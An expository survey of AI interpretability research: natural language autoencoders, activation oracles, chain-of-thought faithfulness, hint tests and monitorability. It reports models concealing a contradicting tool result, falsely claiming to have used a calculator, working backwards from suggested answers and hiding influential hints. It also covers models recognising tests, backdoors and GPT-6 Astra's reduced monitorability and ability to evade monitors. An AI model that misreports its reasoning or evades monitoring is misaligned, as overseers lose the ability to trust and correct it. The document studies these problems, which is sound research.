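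The researchers take this as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) suggests a weaker reading. The activation clearly affects the choice of number, but it could represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency to give a certain output, and the edit would have the same effect in either case. The weaker reading is safer, especially because the behaviour varied with the size of the reward and the researchers could not reproduce it through the version of the model that outside developers use.

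### A tool that returned 492

NLAs are most useful when another method can check the hypotheses they suggest. While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

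The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive the user. The timing fits that interpretation, but the graph supports only the claim about where 491 came from, not the accuracy of the references to deception.

In another case, the researchers could check a hypothesis against the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began and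 hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples. The case is strong evidence that an NLA can help people find the cause of a behaviour, because people can confirm that the faulty examples exist without trusting the NLA. It also shows an advantage of NLAs over methods that answer questions, since few people would have thought to ask whether the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian.

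### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs often confabulate, meaning that their explanations make fluent, specific claims that are false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are accurate 64% of the time when they describe a text's themes, 28% when they name a person, place or other entity, and 24% when they give details such as quotations. The false claims are usually related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention.

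More training does not seem to make the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. In the Qwen2.5-7B project, the share of accurate claims fell from 21% after the normal warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning. That NLA had a higher FVE than the one for Opus 4.6 (0.70 against 0.61) but a far lower share of accurate claims. The models and tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to treat FVE as a measure of accuracy.

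Themes are probably more reliable than details because they affect more of an activation and persist over many words. If a text is about Korean history, the reconstructor needs that information, but naming the wrong king may add little error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring the reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy for the method to be a good check on any single claim.

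They also counted how often a claim about a text's last token had appeared in the descriptions of the nine tokens before it. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The verbaliser describes each activation separately and chooses its words partly at random, so a detail it makes up at one token will often be missing at the next. Repetition is weaker evidence that a claim is true when errors have a lasting cause, such as a tendency the verbaliser learned in the warm start.

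An auditor can check claims about the text against the text itself. Claims about the model's reasoning, such as "the model intends to mislead the grader", are harder to check. The measured error rates do not cover them, so they could be either more accurate or less accurate than claims about the text.

### Picking out an activation without describing it

A description scores well on the reconstruction test if it picks out the right activation, but Šekrst and Geld argue that this is different from explaining the activation. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If the second part were changed to say that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words altered the reconstruction.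 An intervention could show which account was right, because the two accounts predict different effects on the output.

One possible objection is that the deletion experiment found true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that related falsehoods also helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the text. Truth would then matter only because true claims tend to be the closest. They also point out that all the deleted claims were about the text, not the model's reasoning. Their reply seems right. A reward for closeness could still produce mostly true descriptions if close falsehoods were rare, but the measured error rates suggest that they are common.

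Slava Chalnev, who independently devised a very similar method, tested it in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. He generated descriptions of 1,000 activations, turned each description back into an activation and looked for the closest match among the originals. The closest match was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev notes that this mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

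*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured both abilities on one publicly released NLA. The NLA's own reconstructor turned two competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose activation was closer to the real one won. The right description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. But it won only 60.2% of the time against a copy of itself with one claim changed to something false. With 35 test cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from the 50% that guessing would give.

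A person would usually be in a worse position than this judge, which had access to the real activation. But Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true. If it contained errors, some comparisons were between two inaccurate descriptions, which could have lowered the score. He also found that paraphrasing made little difference, so a private code in the wording does not explain the result.

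Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in the analogy "king − man + woman ≈ queen", and gave the result to the verbaliser. With NLAs for four open models, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none contained the subtracted word. The verbaliser had trained only on ordinary activations, so it must have learned something general about how directions in the model relate to words. This makes the descriptions more credible as reports of which concepts are present, but it doesn't show that they are right about what the model does with those concepts.

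### Signs that a model recognises a test

This difficulty matters for one of the main uses of NLAs, which is detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. AI companies test whether their models behave safely, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation.

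Among 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations tested. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in its own text that it might be in a test. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where this was tried. Changing the activations along a direction associated with being tested also moved the rate as expected.

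These results show that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and normal use. Šekrst and Geld note that this could be the artificial style of a prompt or the format of a benchmark, which the same changes would also affect, rather than a belief about being tested. The rate is also not a probability. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA's output showed fewer signs of awareness than the model's own text, apparently because 50 tokens from a very long response often missed the relevant part.

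Someone who mistook the descriptions for the model's actual thoughts could draw the wrong conclusion from what they include or omit. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of any suspicious description as proof of innocence.

### Rewarding true claims

Rewarding accuracy as well as reconstruction is a direct way to reduce confabulation. Bazzani and Mossing added such a reward to an NLA for Qwen3-8B. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original text and several possible continuations, then scored each description's accuracy. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vague.

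One text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's description confidently placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward from the start produced "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university, which is more accurate but less informative. Bazzani and Mossing got better results by training for the usual 500 rounds without the reward, then for 50 more with it. This made the claims about the text substantially more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

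The reward does not penalise a verbaliser for inventing an intention, because Opus 4.8 is instructed to ignore claims it cannot check, including those about the model's inner state. A verbaliser that learns to describe the text accurately might also describe the model's reasoning accurately, but the experiment could not measure this.

Bazzani and Mossing also built tests that resemble an auditor's work:

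- In the first, the NLA's descriptions had to reveal the age of a blog's author, the period in which someone wrote a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B usually answered these questions better from the descriptions than from the text itself, so its activations held information it could not readily report. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone.
- The second asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.
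- In the third, Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact with a broken tool and made one up without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the activations distinguished the invention from a real result. The results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

The original NLA uses activations from one layer at one token. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. With these changes and the brief accuracy reward, the NLA did better on most of their tests. It did not improve at detecting the effect of hints or the age of bloggers, possibly because the activations contain little information about either.

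Further training also had mixed effects. Every score rose in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs kept improving at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal and at naming a concept researchers had added to the activations. But they got worse at identifying when a book was written and at mentioning a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved without showing its work. Reconstruction was still improving, so anyone tracking only that score would have missed the decline. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the lost information was useful to an auditor but contributed little to rebuilding the activation.

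Reading many activations also takes a lot of computation. An NLA for a Claude model writes about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. This helped to reveal made-up facts, which affected the activations throughout the invented passage. It stopped helping once the stretch was longer than the passage. Averaging made secret words harder to find, because they showed up in the activations mainly at the start of the model's reply.

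### Asking an activation a question

An alternative is to train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations. Researchers train the oracle on examples with known answers. For instance, they give a model a hidden instruction to discuss quantum mechanics, then train the oracle to name that topic from an activation in the conversation. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2026) reports that oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had added to a model, such as facts about an invented person, even when that information did not appear in the text.

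An oracle is convenient for an auditor who knows what to look for, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that answers from publicly released oracles were often too vague to prove wrong, and that the oracles made up details when pressed to be specific. Many apparent successes can be explained by the oracle recovering the words near the activation and paraphrasing them, which reveals nothing about the model's deeper state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training examples that discourage this shortcut, and reports modest but significant reductions in both vagueness and invented details.

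### What the model can put into words

Both approaches assume that English can express what an activation contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that the model itself could readily express. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It starts with a matrix for each layer:

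J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

This is the average effect that a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t has on the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts, which separates a general tendency to say a word from the needs of one particular sentence. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result and uses the model's own output weights W_U to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

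lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The result is a ranked list of words. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting in response to the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

Each word in the vocabulary has a direction in a layer's activations, and only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions. Most of the model's features lie outside it. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. More complex internal reasoning depends on the J-space, but fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly do not.

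If this is right, the part of an activation that is easiest to put into words is small, but it is the part an auditor would most want to read. The lens does not show how much of the rest English could express. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss an idea that needs a phrase, though the researchers describe extensions for this. A person can also describe things that a model does not readily report. For example, a model may track how many characters are in a line of text, which a person could describe as "this line has 43 characters so far."

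An NLA might be able to write such a sentence, because its reward depends on the whole activation and not just on the J-space. But the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model and may share its limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it in the activations. The researchers do not know whether an NLA would find the trigger, so an auditor could not rule out a backdoor just because none of the descriptions mentioned one.

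## Does a model's own account show how it reached its answer?

Natural language autoencoders need a model's activations and a second model to describe them, but most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer just read what it wrote. Suppose the bank uses a language model to decide on loans. Before the decision, the model may write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that can run to thousands of words. If a refused applicant asks why, the model writes an explanation. The model's developer may show users a short summary instead of the chain of thought.

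A language model takes its own earlier words as input when it writes later ones, so its chain of thought can affect its answer, while an explanation written afterwards or a summary of the chain of thought cannot. The summary describes the chain of thought rather than the network, so it can repeat the chain of thought's errors and add new ones.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The model's attribution graph shows a different method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model uses two paths at once, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly. In the graph, features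 for numbers of about the right size lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92", and features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model's account is partly right, since the model does use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the account leaves out the estimate, and the graph contains no carried 1. Attribution graphs are incomplete, so they cannot rule out a carrying step altogether.

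The mismatch makes sense given how language models learn. People usually describe carrying when they write about how they did a sum, so training makes a model more likely to describe carrying when asked a question like the researchers'. But any internal process that produces the "95" in "36 + 59 = 95" will reduce the model's prediction error. The people who wrote the training text did not know about the two paths, so they could not have described them. Learning to predict their text therefore trains the model both to add and to explain addition, but does not require the explanation to match the process.

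Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that every explanation requested afterwards has this problem. The program produces the explanation by running the model again to predict more text, and Sarkar says this second run cannot report on the activations behind the first answer because it has no access to them. This seems too strong, because within one conversation, attention heads can copy information from the position where the model computed "95", so the later words can draw on some of that computation. The arithmetic example shows only that they might not.

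Sarkar's practical warning holds either way. He recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a court brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was and that legal databases contained it. The lawyer treated this answer as a check on the earlier text, although ChatGPT had produced both.

### Working backwards from the answer

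A chain of thought comes before the answer, but it can also misdescribe how the model reached that answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it was using the square root of 64. The attribution graph was consistent with this. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation.

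The researchers then gave it the cosine problem again, this time with a message from a user who claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. Changing the suggested answer to the square root problem had no such effect, because the model always calculated the root of 64 as 8. A reader who saw only the text would have had no reason to trust one chain of thought more than the other.

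### Planting a hint

Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to read a graph of this kind, even when the prompt was only tens of words long. In an easier test that uses only text, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and an accurate chain of thought should mention the hint.

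In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of planting cues, such as an answer attributed to an authority. They found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When reinforcement learning made models rely on hints more often, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

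Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. For each of 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, he picked one wrong option at random and used it in all six hints. Five of the hints were sentences or labels added to the question, and the sixth moved the wrong option to the top of the list. In 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, the model switched to the wrong option.

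Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often. Young also scored the same texts with a second method, which counted any text containing certain keywords as an acknowledgement and used a panel of three other language models to judge the rest. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement.

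| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

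The professor's opinion had the second-lowest acknowledgement rate under one method and the highest under the other, probably because the methods differ in how much a chain of thought must show to count as an acknowledgement. If a chain of thought mentions the professor's view, then gives an apparently independent argument for the same wrong option, the keyword method would count it as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asked whether the argument depended on the professor might not.

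For the same reason, the difference between DeepSeek-R1's 39% in Chen's test and 74.8% in Young's does not show progress. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. Whether a hint is helpful or harmful can matter too. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests closed models on medical questions, accordingly uses hints towards both correct and wrong options.

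A high score on this test also would not show that a model's account is accurate overall, because the test covers only the influence that researchers planted. The account could include every planted hint and still be false about everything else that affected the answer.

### Removing or changing the reasoning

Another kind of test checks whether the model uses what it writes. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the total is 408. Researchers can cut the text off after the first step and make the model answer at once. If it still gives 408, it did not need to write the rest. They can also change the 68 to 78 and let the model continue. If it gives 418, it used the written number. If it gives 408, it either ignored that number or corrected it without saying so.

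Lanham and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Claude models in 2023. As Young recounts, they found that the written reasoning influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find when a model settles on its answer. They studied nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of the chain of thought, they applied the model's output weights to its activations at intermediate layers, which gives a probability for each possible next word. They treated the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and compared this with whether the text had stated the answer yet. These two measures agreed at only 61.9% of steps on average.

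Of the mismatches Li and colleagues classified, 58.0% were text that continued after the probability had stopped changing. This text looked like ordinary reasoning, but the models did not seem to need it. When it was replaced with other text, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing nearby or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the chain of thought at one of these steps left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

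Chains of thought can still be useful. A model's commitment to an answer and its text tended to be furthest apart on the problems where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, although this pattern depended heavily on one set of planning problems. A chain of thought can contain a few necessary steps and many unnecessary ones, and readers cannot easily tell them apart.

The method could also miss a conclusion that the model represents in some other way, because it tracks only the probability of one word, the correct answer. Li and colleagues got similar readings from two other methods, and removing the direction for the answer from the activations often changed whether the model was right. This is evidence that the signal matters to the answer, but not that it captures every conclusion the model has reached.

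### Tasks that need written reasoning

Some tasks are too hard for a language model to do without writing down intermediate steps. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fixed stack of layers cannot handle searches of unlimited length, because each step in a search depends on the result of the last and nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take. If the model writes down each result, it can read that result on the next pass and continue for as long as the problem requires.

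The main argument for trusting chains of thought is that if a model must write down its reasoning to succeed, the text has to contain that reasoning, and a reader can catch misbehaviour. Emmons and colleagues made this case in 2025. They argued that the earlier failures involved questions that models could answer without a chain of thought, so the text could justify an answer already chosen. This is probably true of most of the multiple-choice questions in the hint tests, since the hint itself supplies an answer.

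AI companies already use monitors, usually other language models, to read chains of thought and flag misbehaviour. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of the model's behaviour. That property might be what influenced an answer, which steps led to it, or something important about the output, such as whether code cheats on its tests. Monitorability is a lower standard than faithfulness, because a chain of thought could misdescribe most of a model's work and still reveal the cheating.

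Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave four models difficult problems, including medical diagnoses, and kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a chain of thought. In these cases, the chain of thought could not be justifying an answer the model already had. They then measured how much a single fact, such as the patient's sex, affected the answer.

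For each fact, let p₁ be the share of correct answers when the prompt includes it and p₀ the share when it does not. The share of correct answers that must owe something to the fact is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If a model gets 50 out of 100 diagnoses right when told the patient's sex and 40 when not told, this information must have influenced at least 10 of the 50 correct diagnoses, so R is 10/50 = 0.2. If the chain of thought mentions that influence in only 2 of the 50, the monitorability score is (2/50)/0.2 = 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that the chain of thought mentions the influence at least as often as it must have occurred. The score applies to a whole set of answers, because these numbers don't show which diagnoses the information changed.

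On one difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and a clinical fact influenced at least 24%, but the models' accounts almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain how a model can need a chain of thought and still leave something important out of it. To make a diagnosis, a model might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing. It could then take the patient's age into account in a single pass, without needing to write anything about age. They also found failures where the influence seemed inseparable from the written steps, for example because a fact slightly biased many of them.

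A doctor who relied on these diagnoses would surely want to know that the patient's sex had changed one in five of them. Some influences may not deserve a mention, and Bürger and colleagues ignored effects of 8 percentage points or less. They accept that no exact definition separates a key factor from a minor one.

The argument of Emmons and colleagues still holds in a narrower form. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the misbehaviour requires many consecutive steps of reasoning, as long as training has not taught the model to hide or garble them. A model would probably have to write down its plan for a complicated theft, but it could be slightly biased against self-employed applicants without writing anything about it, and the bank could read thousands of its chains of thought without noticing the bias.

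### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI relies on chain-of-thought monitoring as one of its safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, suggested that this concern was justified. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, a document about its capabilities and risks, which reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reproduces a passage in which OpenAI explains that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

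Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone probably does not explain the drop. Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, as *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) notes, so shorter reasoning would have been a benign explanation.

OpenAI also ran adversarial tests that gave the model a reason to avoid detection, and concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under such conditions. In its own tests, OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, unrelated text, and it says the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

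The point about easier tasks fits the argument that monitoring works when a model has to write its reasoning down. But as models improve, they will probably be able to do more tasks without writing out their steps, so monitors may have less reasoning to read.

### What a summary leaves out

Users may see only a summary of a model's chain of thought. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) note that OpenAI's gpt-oss models generate a summary for people to read as well as a chain of thought. Bhambri and colleagues also made their own summaries by instructing another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to condense chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1 to fewer than 100 words each and highlight "key events and outcomes". GPT-4o-mini worked from R1's text, not its activations, so it had no way to correct a false account of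 what R1 had computed.

An instruction like this favours results over the steps that led to them. Suppose the bank's model first decides to refuse an applicant because of her income. It then processes her three years of accounts, reverses that decision, registers uncertainty about whether the third year is complete and finally approves the loan. "The applicant's income and three years of accounts support approval" would be a reasonable summary, but it omits the initial refusal, the order in which the model considered the facts and the uncertainty about the third year. The applicant may not mind, but someone checking the bank's decisions would want to know that the model nearly refused the loan, and that the approval depended on a year of accounts that might be incomplete.

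Information in a model's reasoning can be missing from the answer that users read. In Young's hint test, keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation may be that answers are short and usually include only the arguments that support them. Either way, a user who read only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would not have learned that a hint had changed them. These figures are for answers, not summaries, and a summariser with the right instructions might keep the hint.

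### The traces that teach best

Full chains of thought preserve more, but people find them hard to read. Bhambri and colleagues compared how well different reasoning texts teach a model with how clear people find them. They used questions about events that overlap in time, each with a passage of facts to consult, and prepared four kinds of text:

- DeepSeek-R1's original chains of thought, limited to those that led to a correct answer
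- GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them
- GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the reasoning behind the answers, based on the same chains of thought
- short, correct solutions that a program generated by picking out the relevant facts

Researchers trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of text. Three of the four were most accurate after training on R1's original text. The program's correct solutions generally helped less than the summaries or the explanations.

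Twenty-five people rated each kind of text on a five-point scale, after reading five examples. Their order of preference was almost the reverse. When rating whether they could follow each step without confusion, they gave R1's text 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the correct solutions 4.84. For mental demand, where lower is better, they gave R1's text 4.65 and none of the others more than 2.92.

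The study used one kind of question and small models, and it measured how well a text trains another model, not whether R1 needed that text to reach its own answer. Its participants' ratings still illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Participants also rated whether the reasoning had "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps", and the summaries scored 4.54 and the full text 3.33, although GPT-4o-mini had made the summaries by leaving steps out. Each participant saw only one kind of text, so they could not have known what was missing.

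Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought only to improve performance, and should produce separate explanations for users. This makes sense for readability, but a separate explanation is further removed from the computation than the chain of thought, and the study doesn't show that it would be faithful. The bank could give applicants the readable version and keep the full chain of thought for its auditors.

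## Do explanations help anyone predict what the model will do?

The refused applicant and the bank's auditors can test the model's explanation of its decision by checking what it implies about other cases, though they can't compare it with the true cause, which nobody knows. If the model refused the applicant because she had only two years of accounts, it should approve the same application with a third year added. If it refuses that one too, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Researchers therefore often judge an explanation by how well it lets people predict the model's output, a quality they call simulatability.

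A prediction score is not proof that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful. Both of the algorithms for XOR predict the network's output perfectly, so they would score well whether or not they were faithful. A printout of the weights is faithful, but it would score badly because nobody could predict a decision from it.

### Evaluating explanations with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation, the most convincing and most expensive, tests explanations with real users doing their real work. The bank could measure whether explanations help its loan officers catch more bad decisions, and compare them with explanations written by colleagues. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation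 involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a list. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or measure in use. The reconstruction score for NLAs is a functionally-grounded measure, and it turned out to be a poor guide to whether a description was true.

Simulatability tests usually belong to the middle level. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it, the person also sees the output and works out what change to the input would produce a different one. Later researchers have mostly changed the input themselves and asked the person to predict the new output.

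### Penguins and pork belly

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

For each explanation, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write several related questions. Human annotators judged which answer the explanation implied for each question, if any. The researchers dropped the questions for which it implied nothing, leaving a set C*, and calculated two scores:

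precision = (1/|C*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)],

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″).

Here h(x′) is the answer the annotator expects to question x′, o(x′) is the model's actual answer, and 1[…] is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The function α measures how similar two questions in C* are. If the model gave the expected answer for sparrows and hawks but not for penguins and ostriches, the precision of "all birds can fly" would be 50%. Generality is higher when an explanation covers more varied questions. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork", whether or not either is true.

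GPT-4's explanations had a precision of only about 80% on questions with two possible answers. In one case, it answered that a BLT sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

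Precision also did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not produce explanations that help people predict what it will do. Chains of thought did not do substantially better than explanations written after the answer.

The precision score can detect a bad explanation. When the researchers made a model defend an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But a precision of 80% does not show how much the explanation helped, because annotators might have predicted many of the answers without it. To isolate the explanation's effect, more recent studies such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) have each question answered twice, first without the explanation and then with it.

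### What people do with explanations

Hase and Bansal had already used such a comparison in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), on models that classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes from census data. They tested people on inputs other than the ones explained, and included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs so that participants could not score well on an accurate model just by working out the right answers. Of the five explanation methods they tried, LIME clearly helped with the census data, raising participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. A method that compared inputs with typical examples helped people predict how the model would respond when an input was altered. The other results showed no clear benefit, and participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

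People who can predict a model well may still not use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants could see its formula. Those who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Participants who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

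Explanations can also make people trust a model when they should not. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using tasks that included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, a problem known as over-reliance.

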